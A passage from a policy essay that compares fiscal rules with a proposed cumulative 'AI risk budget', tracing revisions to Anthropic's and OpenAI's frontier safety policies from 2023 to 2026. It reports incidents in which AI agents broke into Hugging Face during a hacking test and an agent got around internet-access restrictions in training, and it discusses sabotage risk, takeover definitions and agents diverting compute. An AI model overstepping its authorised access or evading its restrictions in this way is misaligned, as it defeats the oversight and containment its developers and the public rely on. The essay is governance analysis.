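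Regulators should therefore judge an AI risk budget by its largest overruns as well as its compliance rate and average risk reduction. They should publish the size of every overrun and investigate near misses, such as a release that an examiner stopped at the last moment or one that proved several times riskier than estimated.

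## Limits on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026: commitments made and revised

Economists can test fiscal rules against decades of budgets, but limits on frontier AI date only from 2023, and most are policies that companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times. Because it publishes old versions and explains its changes, it may look less consistent than companies that disclose less.

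### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the American government's levels for handling dangerous microbes. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

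Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements of the next level. It had to have security against theft in place before training a level 3 model, and protection against misuse before releasing one.

The policy also ruled out the marginal-risk argument, that a dangerous model adds little risk if competitors already offer a similar one. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic promised to measure risk against a world without other companies' language models. As a narrow exception, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent.

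But Anthropic kept the power to amend the policy. Under the later versions, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it relaxed some testing requirements. It allowed six months of improvements to a model to accumulate before a full reassessment, instead of three. It also dropped a required sixfold margin of scale between a model that passed its tests and one that might be dangerous.

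Anthropic had recently missed both requirements. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests were three days late and that in one area it had not designed them to establish the margin. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much less safe, and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. These are good reasons, and three days is a trivial delay, but the change resembles what Congress did in 1987, when it raised deficit targets it was failing to meet.

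In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each AI safety level before it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not fall into clear groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic made the next change on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. The change concerned theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Previously, the only insiders that level 3 security was not required to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders.

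Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had lasting access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, so under this definition it no longer had to stop the employees best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and argued that such employees added little to the risk. At level 3, it was mainly concerned that many people with little training would get help with weapons, which was more likely if users got around a public model's safeguards than if an employee stole the weights. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic accepted it just as the standard was about to apply. Britain's Treasury had made a similarly defensible change when it redated the economic cycle.

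### Competitor clauses

By 2025 Anthropic had also widened its exception for emergencies. It might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, an argument it had ruled out in 2023. If it did lower its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to act.

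OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

A competitor clause is an escape clause that ordinary competition can trigger. If all five developers in the illustrative risk budget had one, a careless release by one could free the other four from their limits. OpenAI's condition would slow the decline in safeguards, because each developer would have to stay safer than the competitor it cited. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could relax their safeguards. The developer that wants to use the clause also decides whether the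 competitor's safeguards are comparable.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic never used its clause. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, which Anthropic (2026) now described as a "voluntary framework".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons but dropped its general promise to pause. Two requirements in the old policy became recommendations to the industry. The first was that more capable models have security strong enough to resist theft by governments, and the second was to make a strong case that a highly capable model would not cause a catastrophe.

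Anthropic replaced it with two kinds of document. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and the company publicly grades its own progress towards them. A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. If the explanation relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report.

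Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. It first defined such models as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
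| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can show the same | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces risk more, at no greater cost to Anthropic | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a developer is under the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic also concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation applies. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not have similar ones, but now begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic can therefore proceed when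 the evidence about competitors is unclear, whereas the old policy favoured waiting.

### Moving thresholds

Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic decides that a model has become dangerous. The old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

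On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one. The change made little immediate difference, because Anthropic already had the security that the lower threshold required and had published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. But it removed an early warning from the policy just as the models were approaching the lower threshold.

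Anthropic then redefined the higher threshold in April and again in July. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

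AI speedups that only offset a slowdown do not count toward the threshold. If progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools restore it to normal, they have made progress twice as fast as it would have been without reaching the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady overall pace is a reason to expect the trend to continue. This choice is reasonable, but it means AI could take over much of the company's research without triggering the threshold.

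The new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is harder to classify, because the model has to do more to cross it but the weapon can be less destructive. In February the threshold covered AI that could significantly help a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May it has covered AI that could replace the scarce experts such a team needs to make weapons at least as destructive as COVID-19.

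Some recent changes loosened the policy, but in April Anthropic tightened it by giving the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, the company had to arrange an outside review only if a report covered highly capable models and its public version left out important information.

### The dispute over the rewrite

Anthropic's main justification is a common-pool problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

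Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also believed that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to stop work for a long time, so its staff were under pressure to find that the model had not. American officials had a similar incentive to produce optimistic forecasts when a high deficit estimate would trigger spending cuts.

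Karnofsky argued that ambitious safety goals work best when a company can reach them. The level 3 requirements, for example, had led many departments to cooperate on preventing misuse. But he saw no plausible way to secure models against the most capable governments within a couple of years unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or made a similar sacrifice. He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone, because nine months after Anthropic activated its level 3 protections, it still could not show whether the risk they addressed was high or low. A company that stopped on such uncertain evidence might look alarmist while its competitors carried on.

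Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but gave their own views, were critical at first and became more favourable. They feared that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their policies without adding similar reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. But they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they valued the new information about models used internally.

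Harsher critics replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Some said Anthropic employees had assured them the policy was binding. Karnofsky has described the old promise to pause as "implied", but in 2023 Anthropic explicitly wrote that it committed to pause. However, the company had always said the policy would change, and Karnofsky needed about a year to get this revision through.

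The critics' claim is convincing about the pause but too broad about the rest of the policy. A promise that is slow and embarrassing to change can still influence a company, and the level 3 protections suggest that this one did. The pause was different because it could have made Anthropic lose its market position, and the people who would have ordered it could also remove it from the policy, which they did before it ever applied.

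### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

A few months later, both companies paused some of their work anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

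In September one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause other training and use of its most capable models where they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

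Anthropic's policy did not require its pause. The policy does not promise a delay after security incidents, although since April it has stated that the company remains free to pause in other cases. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for models that reach Critical, its highest risk level. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level for hacking, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Of the pauses, this one comes closest to following a written rule. The later ones appear to have been management decisions in response to particular failures.

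These decisions weaken the claim that competition prevents a leading company from stopping on its own, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for as long as a strict limit might require. The pauses with known end dates lasted weeks, covered only part of each company's work, and ended when the company chose. They also followed incidents that could have damaged the companies' reputations, so caution was partly in their commercial interest. Under a risk budget, a developer would have to stop before anything had visibly gone wrong.

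### Public limits

Governments have also delayed limits on AI. Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The postponed requirements are separate from the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so the delay did not directly loosen a limit on catastrophic risk.

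On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Williams and Freund note that two state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, built on the companies' own safety frameworks. This makes some of the companies' promises enforceable, but it can leave the companies to decide what they promise. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for its legal obligations, so it can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing what a state can enforce against it.

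### Four kinds of loosening, but no budget

The changes to these limits fall into the same four categories as the changes to fiscal rules.

| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests less often and drops its sixfold margin | Re-measurement |
| By May 2025 | Anthropic widens its competitor clause | Revision |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define each level's tests in advance | Revision |
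| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause | Revision |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from level 3 security | Exemption |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Revision |
| February to July 2026 | Anthropic changes its thresholds for automated research | Re-measurement |
| May 2026 | Anthropic changes its threshold for novel weapons | Re-measurement, in both directions |
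| July 2026 | The EU postpones its high-risk requirements | Suspension |

The competitor clauses count as revisions because they changed the text of the commitments, but a developer that invoked one would be suspending or lowering its own limit. The pauses of 2026 do not belong in the table because they temporarily made the companies' conduct stricter.

None of these limits was a cumulative risk budget, because none capped the total probability of catastrophe or deducted the risk of one release from the amount a developer could add later.

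Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a risk budget, because they assess all of its public models together. But in each report Anthropic judges whether the present risk is justified, without counting the risk it has already taken. Suppose it took on 0.05 percentage points of risk between one report and the next, and concluded each time that the benefits were worth it. With two to four reports a year, the total after ten years would be 1 to 2 percentage points, and Anthropic would have complied with its policy throughout.

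## What carries over to an AI risk budget and what does not

A ledger like Switzerland's would add up the risks that Anthropic judges one at a time in its Risk Reports. Experience with fiscal rules also suggests an independent examiner, charges based on things outsiders can check, an escape clause that expires, credit only for verified safety gains, and two votes, a year apart, to loosen the limit. But governments developed these devices for debt, which differs from the risk of catastrophe in at least six ways. Some of these differences weaken the devices, and others make them more necessary.

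### A figure that nobody ever learns

A finance ministry knows last year's deficit within months, but nobody will ever know last year's probability of an AI catastrophe, because a year without one is compatible with a risk of 0.01% or of 5%. Banerjee and Raju's system, which would continually update its risk estimate for a deployed AI, would still have to infer that risk from the AI's behaviour. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that there is no comparable set of past events for an AI catastrophe.

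People may not agree on what counts as an AI takeover. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, a takeover would probably happen in many steps. One assessor might date it from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre, and another from a billion deaths. The first definition covers more cases, so the first assessor would estimate a higher probability even if both held the same views about AI. Regulators would have to write one definition into the rules before anyone made an estimate.

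This difference weakens the ledger, because its entries would be estimates rather than settled figures. It also strengthens the case for safety margins and independent examiners. The AI Futures Project suggests giving several outside assessors the same access as employees and averaging their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The escape clause and the amendment procedure are unaffected, because they determine who may change a limit and how quickly, regardless of what the limit measures.

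### An overrun that nobody can undo

Excess borrowing leaves a government with a debt, but a society that takes too much AI risk in one year and survives owes nothing afterward. If developers then had to offset the overrun, they could truthfully say that the danger had passed and that a smaller allowance would not change the past.

Regulators would be in the same position as the government with houses on the flood plain. Insisting on repayment discourages developers from taking more risk in the expectation of forgiveness, but this reason looks weak once they have taken the risk. Switzerland's parliament had lenders to consider when it refused to cancel the pandemic shortfall. AI regulators would find forgiveness more tempting because it would do no visible harm.

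Some past risk does continue, however. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, from *state hazard*, the danger from each month a model is in operation. Step hazard ends once the step has gone well, while state hazard lasts as long as people use the model, which for a downloadable model could be indefinitely. A ledger could therefore count training once against a developer's allowance and then count each month of use. If each month added 0.001 percentage points, a developer that had exceeded its allowance could stop the additions by withdrawing the model.

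When harm is irreversible, a correction mechanism is less useful and advance approval matters more. Advance approval is also more practical for frontier AI than for a treasury. A treasury makes far too many payments for outsiders to approve each one, whereas Koessler and colleagues think much of the risk from frontier AI could come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

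### No bond market

Lenders can discipline a government before anything goes wrong by charging more interest as its debt rises. Bruegel's *European Union fiscal rules* (2025) notes that France, Italy and Spain had so far declined to use the EU's escape clause to borrow for defence, presumably because they feared how markets would react.

Insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers by charging higher premiums for riskier models, and courts could do so by making developers pay for harm. Both work poorly for a catastrophe. If a company worth 500 billion causes 5,000 billion of harm, its owners lose at most a tenth of the cost of that harm, and outsiders bear the rest. The company's insurer can also run out of money, and the worst catastrophes might leave no court to hear a claim.

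Losses may not make anyone careful for long either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents can divert computing capacity from productive use. In one simulation, a loss reduces AI capacity by 20% in the next period. Useful AI services become scarcer, which gives the agents more reason to work productively, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. That probability rises again as households rebuild the capacity.

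Developers have no lenders to fear, so an AI risk budget depends more than a fiscal rule does on large penalties that take effect unless someone blocks them. Compulsory insurance would still be useful for smaller accidents, because rising premiums might reveal a careless developer early.

### When extra risk helps, and when waiting hurts

Unlike borrowing in a recession, extra AI risk helps only if it averts a larger risk, so a regulator would have to compare two uncertain estimates. Suppose a release seems to add 0.01 points of risk and avert 0.02. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, the release might add 0.03 and avert only about 0.007. The escape clause in an AI risk budget should therefore be narrower than a fiscal one.

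But strictness has its own risks. Gan models a leading developer that divides its growing computing power among customers, research into stronger AI and safety research. The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. In the model, a developer moving at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month period of very rapid progress. If it instead pauses for a year at the start, moves the freed computing power to safety research and then follows its original schedule a year late, the chance falls to 15%.

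The result depends heavily on whether safety research works. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points compared with full speed, because the developer still builds the same models but operates each dangerous one for longer.

A risk budget should therefore also influence what developers do while they wait. The AI Futures Project suggests that they spend about 25% of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. Publishing them would discourage developers from passing off capability research as safety work, because competitors would share the benefits.

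### Months instead of years

Governments budget by the year, but most of the risk from AI could arise within a few months. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three of the 18 months. A regulator that added up the risk only at the end of each year might discover the problem after most of the danger had passed or after a catastrophe had happened.

This favors continuous monitoring over annual accounts. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on LessWrong, points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private American body that uses algorithms to look for market manipulation in reports of every securities transaction. AI regulators could similarly receive automatic reports of large training runs and failed safeguards, but they would first have to decide which patterns indicate danger.

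AI changes quickly, so firm limits also conflict with the need to keep methods current. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and that a regulator must be able to update its requirements without waiting for Congress. The regulator could be free to change the tests and how much each release counts against the budget, while the total stayed fixed unless governments voted twice to raise it. The separation would be imperfect, because a regulator that can reduce how much a release counts can loosen the budget without changing the total.

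### Companies can be compelled, states mostly cannot

A national government has more power over a company than the EU has over a member state. It can refuse a licence or shut down a data centre. Enforcement of an AI risk budget within one country should therefore work better than enforcement of the EU's fiscal rules.

An AI regulator needs protection from both industry and politicians. Several American proposals would copy FINRA, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that they assume industry funding, which could create conflicts of interest. A Lawfare article adds that existing members would benefit from deciding who else must join. It also argues that formal independence no longer protects American agencies much, since the president can now remove their heads at will.

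The order in which governments build these institutions matters too. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI has called for democratic governments, rather than any one company, to decide the pace of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) responds that the blueprint's apparent list of obligations is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. A risk budget also has prerequisites, since nobody can keep its ledger until examiners have access to the models and agreed ways to test them.

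The closest precedent for a risk budget between states is still the Stability and Growth Pact, which the EU's finance ministers enforce. The Takshashila Institution's *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (2026) describes a loop in which insecure states refuse binding commitments, so their agreements are weak and leave them as insecure as before. EU members at least belonged to a union that none expected to leave over a deficit. Rival AI powers have no such bond, so an international AI risk budget would need more outside verification than the Pact and could rely less on penalties.

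### Central banks, carbon budgets and reactors

The LessWrong post *Lord, give me chastity and continence, but not yet* borrows from a different institution, proposing a "global central bank for AI" that might aim to let AI automate 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year. A central bank has a goal and some freedom in how to reach it, which would suit a field where rules soon go out of date. An essay from the Cato Institute quotes the economist Lawrence Summers' 1991 argument that institutions can do the work of rules. But a central bank gets inflation figures every month and can correct most of its mistakes, while an AI regulator would have neither advantage.

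Carbon budgets are closer in form to an AI risk budget, because warming depends mainly on total emissions over time. *Risk Contracts*, the LessWrong proposal to give each person a tiny risk allowance, refers to reducing total "existential risk emissions". In that scheme, as in a carbon budget, those who use the allowance do not set it. Carbon is much easier to count than risk, though, since officials can calculate emissions from the fuel people burn. Trading allowances, which is common for carbon, would also be more dangerous for AI, because the keenest buyers might be the developers that most underestimated their own risk.

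Nuclear power may be the best precedent for measurement. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that their products are safe enough. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can't observe that probability directly either, but they can test pumps and valves, and they have decades of operating records.

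Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an online comparison of AI with several of these fields, calls verification the weakest link for AI. It also notes that drug safety uses uncertainty factors of 100 to 1,000. A factor of 100 would cut a developer's planned risk from 0.020 to 0.0002 points a year, so a serious allowance for ignorance could be very restrictive.

These comparisons suggest how to measure a risk, who should set the limit and how to prove compliance. Fiscal rules add a long record of what happens when the people bound by a limit can also change it.

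### The case that the comparison misleads

A critic could accept all these adjustments and still think that debt is the wrong starting point. Fiscal rules correct a tendency to borrow somewhat too much year after year, and governments can count and repay what they borrow. An AI catastrophe might happen once, and its probability is a matter of opinion, so stating it to three decimal places would suggest more precision than the estimate has.

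The choice of assessors could then determine the outcome. If one assessor puts the risk of a release at 0.02 points and another at 2 points, the average is 1.01 points, about 50 times the first estimate. Replacing the second assessor could turn a forbidden release into a permitted one. A budget might also make developers comfortable with using all of it. The Institute for Fiscal Studies complains that Britain's borrowing limit has become a target, and developers could likewise treat 0.020 points as risk they were entitled to add.

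The comparison with fiscal rules concerns how people loosen limits. Their incentive to do so comes from the benefit of exceeding the limit, whatever it measures. AI developers have already revised their tests, added competitor clauses and dropped a promise to pause, although their policies used capability thresholds rather than probabilities. Governments did much the same with both deficits, which they could count, and output gaps, which they had to estimate.

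This reply is convincing about procedures, but it does not make the risk estimates reliable. If assessors continue to disagree by a factor of 100, no ledger can show whether developers have stayed within a 1% risk limit. Regulators could still apply the fiscal lessons to limits on training and access, and to safeguard requirements, where an expiry date or a second vote works just as well. They should not claim to have capped the probability of catastrophe until the estimates improve.

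### Ten years of the illustrative budget

If the estimates were good enough, the ledger would work as follows. The illustrative budget allows 1 percentage point of risk over ten years, or 0.10 points a year for all five developers together. Suppose they use 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10 points in the first three years, an overrun of 0.05. The regulator recovers the overrun in equal parts over years 4 to 6, which reduces the allowance in each of those years to about 0.083 points.

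During an emergency in year 5, the regulator approves a release that uses another 0.10 points. The developers offset this at 0.02 points a year from year 6 to year 10.

| Year | Ordinary allowance | Ordinary use | Emergency use | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.120 | – | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.130 | – | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 | – | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | – | 0.433 |
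| 5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.617 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.063 | – | 0.680 |
| 7 | 0.080 | 0.080 | – | 0.760 |
| 8 | 0.080 | 0.080 | – | 0.840 |
| 9 | 0.080 | 0.080 | – | 0.920 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.080 | – | 1.000 |

Year 6 is the hardest because the two repayments overlap. Each developer has less than 0.013 points, enough for two public releases at the earlier example's charge of 0.006, instead of the usual three. The emergency release may have prevented more harm than it risked, but the developers still offset all of its risk. Otherwise they would have a reason to exaggerate how much harm each emergency release prevented.

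Under a budget that reset each year, developers who averaged 0.12 points a year would reach 1.2% by the end of the decade. Monthly caps also let risk accumulate. The monthly ceiling in Gan's scenario would allow a total risk of up to 77.2% over 30 months, although the simulated policies that respect it produce much less. Gan notes that a cumulative budget would limit the total directly.

An emergency near the end of the decade would leave too little time for repayment. If it came in year 9 and repayment continued at 0.02 points a year, the total would reach 1.08% by the end of year 10, and the rest of the repayment would fall in the next decade. Regulators could avoid this by setting the ordinary allowance at 0.09 points a year from the start and reserving the other 0.10 points for one emergency.

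A large revision would do more damage. If new evidence showed that the first three years had been three times as risky as the examiner thought, the 0.35 points would become 1.05, more than the whole budget. Regulators would have to forbid any further risk for seven years or raise the limit, and they would probably raise it.

The example also assumes that developers can keep the risk this low. The AI Futures Project gives a cap of about 1% a month for each of three companies as an example of what might be achievable during very rapid progress. At that rate the three together would use up the ten-year budget in about ten days. Even the safest policy Gan describes leaves a 2% risk. If these judgements are right, a 1% budget would amount to a ban until safety research improved, and governments would be tempted to raise it, as Congress did with its deficit targets.

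A looser budget would be hard to justify, though. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for everyone would accept a one-off risk of extinction from AI only if it was below 0.28%. That figure depends on how the model values future consumption, and not every catastrophe would cause extinction. Still, it suggests that the achievable level of risk may be well above the acceptable level.

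### A rival overtakes

Suppose a developer falls behind a rival and asks for a larger allowance. If the rival is in the same country, the regulator can refuse and check whether the rival exceeded its own limit. A foreign rival that has not joined the budget is much harder to deal with.

The participating governments would use the two-vote procedure to decide whether to loosen the limit. They would need independent tests of the rival's models and an estimate of whether loosening the limit would reduce the total risk. A developer's loss of customers would not be enough. The world might be safer with a faster but careful rival in the lead than with a hurried attempt to catch up.

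The procedure would probably be too slow. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Waiting a year between votes could therefore erase the lead. In Gan's scenario, if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can both keep risk within the ceiling and limit the delay to a year.

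Developers could not be expected to hold back voluntarily. Han and colleagues report that, in their race model, the conditions under which developers choose safe work on their own disappear as more developers join.

Governments could agree in advance on a limited response to an outside rival. If the examiner confirmed that the rival was within three months of the lead, the annual allowance might rise by 0.02 points for one year, and developers would offset the increase later. The AI Futures Project would also relax its risk threshold if China accelerated, and respond in kind if China regulated. A small automatic increase would let a careless rival influence everyone's limit, but less than an open-ended exception would. If the rival kept gaining, governments would probably skip the second vote and declare an emergency.

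### A government declares a security emergency

A government might have good reasons to take over AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites research by the think tank RAND that found companies may be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help. It also cites an official American commission that in 2024 called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

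The independent regulator is supposed to decide whether an emergency exists, but the evidence would be secret and the government would control it. Examiners with security clearances could review it and estimate the programme's risk, and a committee of legislators could vote on each renewal. None of them could easily stop a president who believed that a war was coming. The government would be both developer and enforcer, so the advantage of being able to compel companies would disappear.

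The budget would then fail when a decision had to be made. The experience of 2025 is discouraging, even though only financial budgets were involved. The EU proposed a capped escape clause to adapt its fiscal rules to what Bruegel (2025) called the "security emergency", but Bruegel judged that Germany's overhaul of its own debt brake had arguably sidelined the attempt. A powerful country that wants more room than the shared clause allows can often change its own rules.

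The ledger might survive in part. If a government programme added 0.10 points of risk a year for five years, it would use the entire allowance for those years, and private developers would have to add no risk to keep the decade's total at 1%. The government probably would not require that of them. But an examiner with security clearance could still record the extra risk, which would give later legislators a reason to end the programme or tighten other limits. Allied governments would need to see at least the total, or they would have little reason to keep to their own limits.

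### A developer asks to exempt a defensive system

Suppose a developer wants an exemption for the system in the earlier example, which repairs software flaws and adds 0.010 points of risk. The examiner would count the full amount against the risk budget at release, so the dispute would be over how much credit to give later.

To gather evidence, the developer could give the system to half of a group of hospitals and power companies first and to the rest six months later. If the first half suffered many fewer successful attacks, the system probably prevented some of them. This would be a deliberate version of the comparison that economists made between Italian towns. But the trial would measure ordinary attacks, and the examiner would still have to judge how much the system reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

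The examiner could also ask the developer to share the benefits. Companies might publish safety research, but publishing a powerful hacking tool would be reckless, so the developer could instead offer vetted defenders access at cost. If the developer refused, the system might still be useful, but the developer's claim that it was mainly for public protection would be weaker.

The design should hold up better under this pressure than under the other two, because the examiner can allow the release without granting an exemption. It would probably weaken gradually, through credits that were too generous. If each of the five developers received 0.004 points too much every year, the excess would reach 0.20 points over the decade, and the true total would be 1.2% even though every account balanced. A cap on all credits, say 0.05 points over the ten years, would limit the error but deny credit to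 some systems that had earned it.
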